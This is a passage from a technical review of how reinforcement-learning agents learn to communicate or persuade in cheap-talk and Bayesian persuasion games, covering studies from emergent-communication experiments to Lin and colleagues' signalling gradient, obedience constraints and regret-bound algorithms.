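The free channel made no real difference to the self-interested agents. Their total fell from 0.77 to 0.75, a tiny change beside a standard deviation of 0.22, and their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol. Agents that shared the total reward did use the channel, and Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suspected that the self-interested agents failed to use it partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a liar. The table also shows that sharing the reward mattered far more than talking, raising the total from 0.77 to 0.95 with every channel closed.

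Later the same year, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried paying agents to be influential. Their agents gathered apples in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, where each does better in the short run by free-riding but all do better if everyone cooperates. At every step each agent also sent a symbol, which the others saw at the next step. The reward for sending it was $\alpha e+\beta c$, where $e$ is the sender's ordinary reward from the game and $c$ measures how far the symbol moved the other agents' behaviour. For a single receiver that sees $o$ for itself,

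$$c=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\sigma,o)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid\sigma,o)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the receiver's policy averaged over the signals that the sender might have sent instead. If the receiver would have acted the same way whatever it was told, $c$ is zero.

Agents that learned to send symbols from the ordinary reward alone showed almost no sign of coordinating through them. With the influence reward, the group's total reward was significantly higher for most of training. Jaques and colleagues argue that such influence can't hurt the receiver, because it learns only from its own game reward and will ignore messages that don't help it. In support, they found that agents influenced more often tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds.

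The argument assumes that the receiver has correctly learned how useful the messages are, and the correlations could partly reflect training runs that went well in every respect. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time, and that one-off encounters might turn out differently. The senders were also not self-interested in the usual sense, since the best results in Cleanup came with $\alpha=0$, where agents chose their symbols without regard to their own payoff.

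### How much conflict communication survives

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) showed that self-interested agents could learn to communicate with no such bonus. It used a game in which the degree of conflict can be set exactly. The sender sees its target, drawn at random from a circle, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. The receiver's target lies $b$ degrees further round than the sender's, and each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. At $b=0°$ their interests are identical. At $b=180°$ the two losses always sum to 180°, so reducing one agent's loss raises the other's by the same amount.

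Without communication, each agent's expected loss is 90° and the sum is 180°. If the sender reveals its target, the receiver goes to its own target. The sender then loses $b$ and the receiver loses 0, and no other point gives a sum lower than $b$. Honesty therefore maximizes social welfare at every level of conflict, but it makes the sender better off than silence only when $b$ is below 90°.

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents at seven levels of conflict, 30° apart. At each level they searched over 100 combinations of settings and reported the best. The lowest sum of losses rose roughly in proportion to $b$. Communication became "chaotic and negligible" at 120°, and at 180° it was absent after some early instability. The agents generally did not settle on fixed policies but kept changing their codes while their losses stayed low, so Noukhovitch and colleagues averaged over the last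 ten rounds of training.

A lower total loss did not always mean that both agents had gained. In a second set of runs, the sender transmitted a number with random noise instead of a symbol, and the total loss fell. But at 120° and 150° the receiver found its own target almost perfectly, while the sender usually lost about $b$, more than it would have lost by staying silent. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation by the receiver, and reserve the word "communication" for exchanges that benefit both sides. The sender apparently failed to learn to hide its information. When the researchers changed how its network represented the noise, the losses became much more even. Before that change, social welfare was above the silence baseline but the sender was below it, which could not happen to a sender able to commit to silence.

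They then returned to the negotiation game but could not reproduce the result for free symbols, even after several weeks of work and with help from the original team. In their version, the outcome with free symbols was almost the same as with no channel, and the agent that moved first took nearly everything in both cases. To find out why, they replaced the symbols with a much simpler choice of whether to show or hide each part of a proposal. The second agent tended to show its proposals. The first agent, which was already winning without communicating, hid everything and so avoided the more even split that visible proposals would have brought.

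So Cao and colleagues' agents may have failed to communicate because one of them had nothing to gain from it, not because communication was too hard to learn. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by changing how a game ends, so that an agent had to repeat the other's last proposal to accept it. That is difficult when the proposals are hidden, so silence became bad for both agents. With the new rule, self-interested agents learned to use the free symbols, and both earned more on average than without a channel, though their rewards fluctuated and the total stayed low.

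Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that communication emerges only if both agents can benefit from it. This helps predict when learning will fail, but mutual benefit isn't sufficient, since the professor and recruiter with identical payoffs could both benefit and still end up babbling. The conclusion also holds only under their narrow definition of communication, because their own noisy senders passed on a lot of information at a loss.

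### A Q-learning sender and an optimal receiver

These experiments show what some agents learned, but not what others will learn. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) offers some theory by simplifying the receiver. It studies Crawford and Sobel's game on a grid of $K$ evenly spaced states from 0 to 1, with as many signals as states. As before, the receiver loses $(a-s)^2$ and the sender loses $(a-s-b)^2$, where $b$ is the sender's bias.

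The sender uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,\sigma)$ for every state and signal, which estimates the payoff from sending that signal in that state. After each round it updates only the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,\sigma)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,\sigma)+\alpha\,u,\qquad u=-(a-s-b)^2+\text{noise}.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the latest payoff gets. (Q-learning usually adds a term for future rewards, but here each state is independent of the last one, so Calvano and colleagues drop it.) The sender then chooses its signals by

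$$\varphi(\sigma\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q(s,\sigma)/\tau}}{\sum_{\sigma'}e^{Q(s,\sigma')/\tau}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ starts high, so the sender chooses signals almost at random. As $\tau$ falls over time, the sender more often picks the signal with the best estimate. Throughout, it sends a random signal with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

The receiver always knows the sender's current scheme, including how often the sender experiments, and chooses the average state given the signal. It doesn't try to train the sender by punishing signals it dislikes. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to a large population of hosts, none of whom can affect the algorithm alone.

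The sender cannot commit to a signalling scheme even if the receiver knows it, so this is not Bayesian persuasion. When the sender tries a different signal, the receiver can't tell that this is an experiment and responds as usual. The sender therefore learns each signal's payoff separately in each state, and never accounts for how using a signal in one state will change the receiver's response to it in others.

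Babbling can break up through chance changes in how the sender signals. In an example with five states (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and no bias, the sender starts by sending each of five signals with probability 0.2 in every state, and the receiver always chooses 0.5. If chance then raises the probability of one signal, "blue", to 0.3 in state 1 and lowers the other four to 0.175 each in that state, the receiver's best response to "blue" rises to about 0.545, and its best response to any other signal falls to about 0.487.

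In state 1, the sender's loss is now 0.207 if it sends "blue" and 0.263 if it sends any other signal, so its estimate for "blue" goes up and it sends "blue" more often. In state 0, the loss is 0.298 for "blue" and 0.237 for the others, so it sends "blue" less often. Both changes move the receiver's response to "blue" further towards 1, which strengthens both incentives, so a small chance difference has started to give "blue" a meaning.

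The recruiter got stuck because it could only hire or reject, and a weak hint was not enough to change its decision. This receiver can adjust its action by any amount, so even a weak hint changes its action and gives the sender something to learn from. Whether the agents escape babbling therefore depends on the game as well as the learning rule, and the escape here does not carry over to the letter example.

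**Why 98 percent**

Calvano and colleagues proved that, with no bias, if learning settles down, it ends close to an equilibrium with three properties. Each signal covers an unbroken run of states, the middle state has its own signal or signals, and neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one state. These properties limit how much information the sender can lose. On a grid of 21 states, the worst case reveals the middle state and each of its two neighbours exactly, then groups the remaining states on each side into runs of two, three and four, moving outwards.

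A run of $N$ states adds $N(N^2-1)$ to the receiver's error. Babbling puts all 21 states in a single run, which gives an error of $21\times440=9{,}240$. The worst case gives $2\times(6+24+60)=180$, just under 2 percent as much. Learning therefore achieves at least 98 percent of the available surplus, counting silence as 0 and honesty as 100 percent. This guaranteed share approaches 100 percent as the grid becomes finer.

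Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from a babbling start and 1,000 from a fully honest one. Every run settled, with the first group securing between 98.0 and 99.5 percent of the surplus and the second between 98.5 and 99.7 percent. No run in either group ended with full honesty, although that would have been best for both agents. The cause is experimentation: because any signal may be random, the receiver learns to keep its action slightly closer to 0.5 than the signal suggests. In a low state, the sender can correct for this by sending the signal of an even lower state. As such corrections repeat, states near each end of the scale end up sharing signals. When the temperature fell very slowly to a very low level, the sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

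### Signals that never settle

Calvano and colleagues proved that once the sender's bias exceeds 0.025 on the 21-state grid, learning has zero probability of settling at any of the game's equilibria. Since learning can only settle near an equilibrium, it never settles.

Learning can undo the two-interval equilibrium for $b=0.1$, in which the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. This equilibrium needs only two signals, so the other 19 on the grid could be idle. The sender still sends each idle signal occasionally as a random experiment, equally often in every state, so the receiver responds to it with about 0.5. In state 0.4 the sender wants exactly 0.5, but its usual signal gets it 0.65. It therefore learns to send an idle signal there, and the equilibrium starts to break down. Sobel and Crawford's equilibrium avoids this because the receiver can treat an unexpected signal as if it were one of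 the usual two. If the sender instead uses several signals as synonyms, small differences between them grow, just as they do under babbling.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the signals ended up cycling, which Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. The highest states shared one or more stable signals. Below a cutoff, the sender came close to revealing the state, but in each state it could get a higher action by using the signal for a higher state. As it did this in one state after another, the signal for the lowest state fell out of use. The receiver then came to associate that signal with 0.5, the sender started using it for states near the middle, and the cycle repeated.

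Both agents did better under these cycles than in the game's best equilibrium. The reason they gain together lies in the quadratic losses. The receiver always chooses the average state for the signal it gets, so its errors average to zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-s-b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(a-s)^2\big]+b^2.$$

The sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus a constant, so anything that makes the signals more useful to the receiver helps both agents equally. Averaged over all states, honesty is therefore best for the sender too. The sender has an incentive to exaggerate only after it has seen the state. The table shows the expected payoffs when the state can be any number between 0 and 1. These payoffs are close to those on the grid.

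| Bias | Outcome | Sender | Receiver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Silence | −0.093 | −0.083 | −0.177 |
| 0.1 | Best equilibrium | −0.041 | −0.031 | −0.072 |
| 0.1 | Honesty | −0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 0.2 | Silence | −0.123 | −0.083 | −0.207 |
| 0.2 | Best equilibrium | −0.101 | −0.061 | −0.162 |
| 0.2 | Honesty | −0.040 | 0 | −0.040 |

The cycling signals produce a total payoff between those of the best equilibrium and honesty. So a self-interested sender with no commitment raised the total well above the silence baseline but left it below the honesty baseline. However, this game makes such a result easier to get, because the sender can't gain at the receiver's expense as long as the receiver responds optimally. In the letter example, the professor's best scheme does gain at the receiver's expense.

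Lowering the temperature slowly, which prolongs exploration, helped the sender reach full honesty when there was no bias. When there was a bias, slowing the decline beyond some point reduced the sender's final payoff, and the receiver's must have fallen too, since the two payoffs move together. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a designer who isn't sure whether interests conflict may prefer to end exploration sooner, even if they are patient and don't mind the losses from the experiments themselves.

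### When the receiver has to learn as well

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023), Condorelli and Furlan had already simulated the same kind of game with a receiver that also learns from reward. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5, with six states, six signals and eleven actions. Both agents updated their estimates by the rule above and chose by the same temperature formula, but they did not keep experimenting at random, so exploration died out.

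Here the signals did settle, usually at an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached the most or second most informative equilibrium, and they tended to reach the second when the sender was almost indifferent between the two. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium on this grid. Below 0.1, the agents communicated perfectly only when the bias was nearly zero, and otherwise reached less informative equilibria than were available. Wherever an informative equilibrium existed, both agents did better than under babbling.

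At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, Condorelli and Furlan's learners settle at an equilibrium, while Calvano and colleagues' learners keep cycling and earn more than any equilibrium would give. Much of the difference probably comes from how the receiver responds to idle signals, meaning those the sender isn't using. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the sender nine signals for six states, it learned to avoid the redundant ones because the receiver's responses to them gave it no reason to use them. As exploration dies out, their receiver gets no new experience of an idle signal and keeps its old response. Calvano and colleagues' receiver always works out a new response of about 0.5, which gives the sender a reason to leave the equilibrium.

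The effect of exploration also differs between the two studies. Condorelli and Furlan found that more exploration brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium, even with a bias. Their receiver needed the extra experience to learn what the signals meant, while Calvano and colleagues' receiver knew from the start.

Calvano and colleagues prove that their results also hold when the receiver doesn't know the sender's scheme perfectly but updates its response gradually, provided that its learning rate becomes arbitrarily large relative to the sender's as training goes on. The receiver then has time to catch up with each small change in the scheme before the next one. Two programs with the same learning rule and learning rate don't meet this condition. Condorelli and Furlan's agents were such a pair, and they communicated well but did not beat the best equilibrium. Their receiver also treated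 idle signals differently from Calvano and colleagues' receiver, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the gap in results comes from learning speed.

A sender can gain at the expense of a receiver that adapts too slowly, which it cannot do in the same way against one that always responds optimally. Suppose the bias is 0.1, the 21 signals fully reveal the state, and the sender then starts using the next signal up in every state below the top. A receiver that notices immediately loses nothing. One that still relies on the old code chooses an action 0.05 too high, so its loss rises from 0 to 0.0025 while the sender's falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. Total payoff rises because the action is now halfway between what the two agents want. If the sender moves up one more step before the receiver reacts, the sender gets exactly what it wants, the receiver loses 0.01, and total payoff returns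 to its level under honest signalling.

What happens after many such steps is an open question. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a sender learning against an outdated receiver would overcorrect and send increasingly extreme signals, until the cycles either widened or collapsed into babbling. They have not proved or simulated this.

Condorelli and Furlan did find one case, with low states more likely than high ones, in which the sender ended up with more than its babbling payoff and the receiver with less. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions. The receiver could have avoided the loss by ignoring the signals, but it did not learn to do so.

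## Training a sender to persuade: the signalling gradient and the obedience constraints

Self-interested senders that learn from reward alone often end up babbling, and in the letter game a sender without commitment can't do better than silence. Lin and colleagues tried to solve this by changing how the sender learns. Their update rule, the signalling gradient, adds a term for the gradient through the receiver's policy. They also penalized the sender for sending a signal when the receiver would have done better to respond as if it had received a different one. The case for the extra term is weaker than they suggest. The penalty matters more, because it largely takes the place of the commitment assumed in Bayesian persuasion.

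### The Markov signalling game

Lin, the first author, explains the setting in a blog post about two pirates who share a ship but want to reach different islands. The helmsman steers but knows only where the ship is. The navigator has a map of both islands but can't steer. The navigator might direct the ship to his own island most of the time and allow a detour whenever the helmsman's island is close. The helmsman would then do better by following these directions than by wandering.

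The formal version is the Markov signalling game. Each time step has the same order of events:

1. The sender sees the full state $s$.
2. The receiver gets an observation $o$ with probability $q(o\mid s)$. The sender sees this too.
3. The sender picks a signal $\sigma$ with probability $\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s,o)$.
4. The receiver picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)$.
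5. The sender gets the reward $R^i(s,a)$ and the receiver gets $R^j(s,a)$. The environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

Here $\eta$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the two agents' neural networks. As in the one-shot game, the signal does not directly affect either agent's reward. It also does not directly affect the next state. The letter game is the special case where each episode has one step and the recruiter observes only the letter.

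The receiver has no memory within an episode. It responds only to its current observation and signal, so it can't punish a lie later in the episode. It can only learn to trust the signals less over the course of training, as $\theta$ changes.

### The signalling gradient

In a one-step game where the receiver sees only the signal, the sender's expected payoff is

$$J(\eta)=\sum_s \mu(s)\sum_\sigma \varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid \sigma)\,R^i(s,a).$$

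Training moves $\eta$ in the direction that raises $J$. If both $\varphi$ and $\pi$ might depend on $\eta$, the product rule gives one term for each. Since $\nabla\varphi=\varphi\,\nabla\log\varphi$, and likewise for $\pi$, both terms turn into averages that the agents can estimate by playing the game:

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R^i(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta\log\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R^i(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid\sigma)\big].$$

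In longer episodes, today's signal also affects which states come later. Lin and colleagues deal with this in the same way as the standard policy-gradient proof, by writing the value of each state in terms of the value of the next one and unrolling the recursion. The result has the same form:

$$\nabla_\eta V^i\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}\big[W^i(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta\log\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s,o)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[W^i(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)\big].$$

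This is the signalling gradient, and its second average is the extra term. $W^i(s,a)$ is the sender's expected return after the receiver takes action $a$ in state $s$, and both averages weight each state by how often play visits it.

A sender that treated its signal as an ordinary action would instead use

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[Q^i(s,o,\sigma)\,\nabla_\eta\log\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s,o)\Big],$$

where $Q^i$ is its expected return after sending $\sigma$. Lin and colleagues argue that this ordinary gradient doesn't depend on the receiver's action and is therefore biased, meaning that it is wrong even on average.

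### Is the ordinary gradient biased?

The ordinary gradient does take the receiver's action into account, because

$$Q^i(s,o,\sigma)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)\,W^i(s,a).$$

While the receiver's parameters stay fixed, the receiver is part of the sender's environment. The sender therefore needs no special term for the chance that the receiver will ignore it, just as the agent in the three-cell corridor needed none for the chance that its step would fail. If the signals are discrete, the receiver's policy is a table of probabilities. Changing $\eta$ changes how often the sender uses each signal but not the probabilities in the table, so the extra term is exactly zero and the ordinary gradient is unbiased.

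Suppose the recruiter hires with probability 0.8 after letter A and 0.1 after letter B, and the professor writes A for a fraction $y$ of weak students. Weak students earn him $\tfrac23[0.8y+0.1(1-y)]$, which rises with $y$ at the rate $\tfrac23\times0.7\approx0.467$. The ordinary policy gradient gives

$$\tfrac23\Big[y\cdot 0.8\cdot\tfrac1y-(1-y)\cdot0.1\cdot\tfrac1{1-y}\Big]\approx 0.467,$$

which is the same number.

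The extra term can be nonzero only if the receiver's action probabilities depend on $\eta$ in a way that the ordinary gradient leaves out. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues split the term into two parts, one through the signal and one through the receiver's parameters $\theta$.

**Through the signal.** One can't differentiate a choice between "hire" and "don't hire", so Lin and colleagues use a standard technique called Gumbel-Softmax. It starts from an exact way of sampling: add independent random noise $g_k$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each signal $k$, and pick the signal with the highest total. It then replaces that pick with a smooth blend, in which signal $k$ has the weight

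$$z_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\varphi_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big((\log\varphi_m+g_m)/\tau\big)}.$$

If the two signals have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the noise is 0.2 and 1.1, the totals are −0.31 and 0.18, so the sender picks the second signal. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the blend is 38 percent first signal and 62 percent second. At 0.1, it is more than 99 percent second. The blend changes smoothly with $\eta$, so the sender can calculate how a small change in its network would have changed the receiver's action. A common variant sends the pure signal and uses the blend only to compute the gradient.

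This gives the sender another way to estimate an effect that the ordinary gradient already measures, so adding the two estimates counts the effect twice. For example, suppose a continuous signal is $\eta$ plus standard normal noise, and the receiver responds so that the sender's expected payoff is three times the signal. The true gradient is 3. The ordinary gradient averages 3 and the derivative through the signal is also 3, so their sum averages 6. Because the formula gives the gradient only up to a constant factor, a doubling would go unnoticed. With discrete signals, the blended version is only an approximation, because the receiver's response to a mixture of two letters can differ from its responses to the letters themselves.

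The extra term may still help in practice. The ordinary gradient is right on average but can vary a lot from sample to sample, and an approximation with less noise may train the sender faster. An advantage in experiments therefore wouldn't show that the ordinary gradient was biased.

The sender's scheme also determines the experience that the receiver learns from, and so its future parameters. The ordinary gradient does leave out this effect. Lin notes in his blog post that the receiver faces a different environment each time the sender updates its scheme.

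Suppose the recruiter hires with probability $q$ after letter A and never after letter B, and the professor writes A for every strong student and half of the weak ones. Increasing the fraction of weak students who get A raises his payoff at the rate $\tfrac23q$ if $q$ stays fixed. But if the recruiter then takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$, the same increase lowers $q$ at the rate $\tfrac23\alpha$. Two thirds of all students get letter A, so this lowers the professor's payoff at the rate $\tfrac49\alpha$. With $q=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the immediate gain is 0.533 and the loss is 0.044. Looking one step ahead is therefore far from enough to stop him exaggerating. Most of the loss from exaggerating comes over many updates, as the recruiter stops hiring.

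The extra term would be a real correction if it tracked this effect. The appendix shows how to approximate it with the receiver's next update, but Lin and colleagues leave studying its effect to future work.

### Signals that describe and signals that command

In the one-shot problem, the sender recommends an action, and the obedience constraint ensures that taking it is in the receiver's interest. Lin and colleagues first extend this to longer episodes by replacing the prior with $d(s)$, the frequency with which play visits each state, and the receiver's immediate payoff with its expected return $W^j(s,a)$. They then argue that recommendations work poorly for learning agents. With only as many signals as actions, the receiver either follows the sender's recommendations or ignores them. A sender that is still learning will often recommend the wrong action, and the receiver may start ignoring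 it before its recommendations improve.

They therefore let signals describe the state, so that several signals can lead to the same action or mixture of actions. They compare this redundancy to using a larger neural network than the task needs. The letter experiment doesn't test the idea, because it has only two signals for two actions. Spare signals can also cause problems. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sender used them to break out of equilibria.

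Once signals no longer name actions, the constraint has to take a different form. The extended obedience constraint requires, for every pair of signals $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$,

$$C(\sigma,\sigma')=\sum_s d(s)\,\varphi_\eta(\sigma\mid s,o)\sum_a\big[\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)-\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma')\big]\,W^j(s,a)\ \ge\ 0.$$

In the states where the sender uses $\sigma$, the receiver's usual response to $\sigma$ must earn the receiver at least as much as its usual response to $\sigma'$ would have.

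In the letter game, let the recruiter hire with probability $q_A$ after letter A and $q_B$ after letter B, and let the professor write A for a fraction $x$ of strong students and $y$ of weak ones. Then

$$C(A,B)=(q_A-q_B)\left(\tfrac13x-\tfrac23y\right).$$

If the recruiter hires more often after A, the constraint requires $y\le x/2$, as the original one did. If the recruiter hires equally often after either letter, $C(A,B)$ is zero whatever the professor does, so the constraint always holds.

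This matters because the original constraint compares each recommendation with every possible action, including the one the receiver would take without advice. That comparison guarantees that the receiver, and hence the sum of the two payoffs, does at least as well as under silence. The extended constraint compares only responses the receiver already gives to some signal, so a recruiter that hires everyone satisfies it while losing 1/3 per student. If the recruiter's payoff from a weak hire is −4 instead of −1, the constraint still holds, but the two payoffs sum to −4/3 per student, compared with 0 under silence.

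Lin and colleagues state in a lemma that the extended constraints give the same optimum as the original ones. The example of the recruiter that hires everyone shows that this can't be true for every receiver policy. The constraints also hold automatically for a receiver that responds perfectly, because its response to each signal is already the best available. They have an effect only when the receiver distinguishes between signals but trusts some of them more than it should. In training, they discourage the sender from exploiting trust that the receiver hasn't yet had time to withdraw.

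*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), by other researchers, applies the extended constraints to signals in natural language, such as reference letters, where a message can have several shades of meaning and needn't correspond to a single action. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) instead requires the receiver's expected payoff from the sender's advice to be at least what it could earn by itself. Under this test, a receiver that reacts to all signals alike no longer passes automatically.

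### A penalty with preset weights

Lin and colleagues enforce the extended constraint by adding a penalty to the sender's update:

$$\eta\ \leftarrow\ \eta+\nabla_\eta V^i+\sum_{\sigma,\sigma'}\lambda_{\sigma,\sigma'}\,\nabla_\eta\min\{0,\hat C(\sigma,\sigma')\}.$$

The hat marks an estimate from sampled play. When a constraint holds, the minimum is zero and the constraint doesn't affect the update. When the sender violates a constraint, the update pushes the sender back towards satisfying it, with a strength that depends on the weight $\lambda$.

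Lin and colleagues call this the Lagrangian method. The usual version adjusts the penalty weights until the constraints hold, but here the designer sets them in advance, so the sender can still break a constraint if his gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the recruiter always hires after letter A and never after B, and the professor already writes A for every strong student. Beyond $y=\tfrac12$, increasing $y$ raises his payoff at the rate $\tfrac23$ and his penalty at the rate $\tfrac23\lambda$. He therefore stops at one half if $\lambda$ is above 1 and recommends everyone if it is below 1. If he gets 2 for each hire instead of 1, the threshold for $\lambda$ becomes 2. If his payoff also appears twice in the signalling gradient, the threshold doubles again, because the penalty's gradient has no matching extra term. Lin and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights automatically, but the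 preset weights performed better.

The estimate of the penalty's gradient has its own bias. Changing the sender's scheme changes which states the agents reach, but Lin and colleagues left this effect out because they could not find a way to include it. This makes no difference in the letter game, where the students' quality doesn't depend on what the professor writes, but it can matter in longer episodes. The estimate also treats the receiver's response to each signal as independent of $\eta$. Making the same assumption in the signalling gradient would reduce it to the ordinary gradient.

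The penalty can't restore communication once the agents are babbling. When $q_A=q_B$, both $C(A,B)$ and its gradient are zero, so the penalty doesn't change the sender's policy. If the recruiter still hires more often after A, a professor who writes A equally often for strong and weak students violates the constraint, and the penalty pushes the professor towards more informative letters. The penalty therefore has to make the signals useful before the receiver stops distinguishing between them.

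### Is the commitment assumption really gone?

Lin's blog post describes the commitment assumption as "canceled". He argues that training reproduces the reputation-building that usually justifies the assumption. Because both agents start with nearly random policies, he says, the sender has to earn the receiver's trust, so there is no need to assume a promise.

The method still relies on commitment, but the commitment comes from the training procedure instead of a public announcement. The sender never announces its scheme, and the receiver learns the meaning of signals from experience. Without commitment, the letter game has no equilibrium in which the professor gets more than zero, and in the experiments only senders with the penalty approached 2/3, his payoff with commitment. The penalty can take them there because it changes the sender's objective. Suppose training ends with the recruiter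 trusting letter A and the professor writing it for half of the weak students. If the designer then removed the penalty and let the professor respond freely to that recruiter, he would write A for everyone and earn 1 instead of 2/3. He keeps to the original scheme because the designer trained him to and then froze his policy.

The method also gives the sender a lot of access to the receiver. To calculate the signalling gradient, the sender differentiates through the receiver's network, and to calculate the penalty, it needs the receiver's policy and observations and an estimate of the receiver's future rewards. Lin and colleagues defend this as centralized training, a common practice in which agents share information in a simulator and then act separately. They suggest treating the receiver as a "dummy" and expect the trained sender to persuade any rational, self-interested agent it meets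 later. But in the letter experiments, some runs used signal 1 for strong students and others used signal 0, so a new receiver would have to be told what the signals mean or learn it from experience. If someone tells it the scheme truthfully and the sender keeps to that scheme, the method again relies on the three steps of commitment.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that dropping commitment raises another problem, because a far-sighted recruiter could refuse to hire anyone for a while, even when the letters are worth following, to force the professor to be more honest. They say the best receiver policy is then undefined, and suggest requiring some slack in the constraints so that following the signals gives the receiver a clearly higher reward than not following them. According to the blog post, their experiments used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward one step later counted for a tenth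 as much, and later runs worked with values up to 0.8.

There is better support for the idea that learning can replace a promise in Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. (This is Tao Lin, not Yue Lin of the 2023 paper.) In their model, the receiver chooses how it will respond to each signal before the sender chooses that round's scheme, and the sender promises nothing. The receiver uses a no-regret algorithm: over many rounds, its average payoff falls only negligibly short of what the best fixed response to each signal would have earned. Lin and Chen prove that a sender can then get close to its full committed payoff, $U^*$, by using one suitable scheme in every round. If the receiver's total regret over $T$ rounds is $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, the sender's average payoff is at least

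$$U^*-O\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T}\right).$$

The receiver doesn't need to be told the sender's signalling scheme, because it learns to respond well to whatever the sender keeps doing. This supports Lin and colleagues' argument about reputation, but only for a sender that optimises its payoff over the whole sequence of rounds. A sender that follows the gradient of its immediate payoff would abandon the scheme as soon as the receiver learned to follow its signals, unless something like the penalty prevented this.

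*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that even a sender that can't commit can reach the full persuasion payoff in some equilibrium if the receiver has an action that works as a punishment. The paper's senders persuade by running experiments, so the result doesn't apply to a professor who can write whatever he likes.

### Algorithms with guarantees

Lin and colleagues do not prove that their two agents will settle on a good outcome. Other work does give guarantees for senders that learn, but nearly all of it keeps the commitment assumption and uses a much simpler receiver.

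These guarantees usually bound the sender's regret, which is the total payoff it loses over $T$ rounds compared with always using the best persuasive scheme. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, running a hundred times as many rounds multiplies regret by ten, so the average loss per round falls to a tenth.

Wu and colleagues introduced the Markov persuasion process. As in the Markov signalling game, the receiver's action affects the next state, but here everyone sees the state. The sender's private information is a separate outcome, drawn afresh at each step. In the ride-sharing example, the state might be the general supply of drivers and the outcome the details of current ride requests. A new receiver arrives at every step, knowing the prior and its own payoffs. It sees the sender's public scheme, takes the best immediate action and leaves. If the sender knows the whole environment, it can find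 its best scheme by working backwards from the last step and solving a linear program in each state.

The sender in their learning problem knows the receivers' payoffs but not its own payoffs, the prior or how states change. Their algorithm, OP4, uses optimistic estimates of the sender's payoffs from unfamiliar actions, which encourages exploration. It is pessimistic about the prior, using only schemes that would be persuasive under every prior still consistent with the data. Suppose the professor knows only that between 30 and 36 percent of students are strong. He has to plan for 30 percent, so he can recommend at most $0.30/0.70$, or 43 percent, of the weak students. If the true share is one third, his payoff is 0.619 instead of 0.667 and the recruiter's is 0.048 instead of zero, so his ignorance shifts some of the payoff to the recruiter without changing the total.

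OP4's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ if every action is clearly the receiver's best choice with at least some minimum probability. Without such a condition, a tiny error in estimating the prior could make it impossible to recommend some action persuasively.

In many longer problems, the sender can't avoid giving some bad advice while it learns. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design: Learning to Persuade in the Dark*, study a single far-sighted receiver who makes a series of decisions in each round. The sender knows both agents' payoffs but not the probabilities of the random events. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, that the sender's advice is worth following in every round. They therefore also measure the receiver's regret, which is what it loses by following the advice instead of its best alternative plan. They assume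 that the receiver always follows the advice.

If the sender sees the results of all random events after each round, both agents' regret can be of order $\sqrt T$. If it sees only the events that came up in play, it has to trade off its own regret against the receiver's. For any $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1, Bernasconi and colleagues achieve sender regret of about $T^\alpha$ and receiver regret of about $T^{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha/2\}}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives regret of 1,000 for the sender and about 32,000 for the receiver, while $\alpha=\tfrac23$ gives 10,000 for each.

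*Markov Persuasion Processes* (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) also studies a stream of short-sighted receivers, but the sender starts out knowing nothing, not even the receivers' payoffs. It therefore has to try recommendations to learn which ones are good for them. When the sender gets feedback only on the actions that receivers take, the best possible trade-off is sender regret of about $T^\alpha$ against a total loss to receivers of about $T^{1-\alpha/2}$. The paper's algorithm achieves this trade-off for every $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1.

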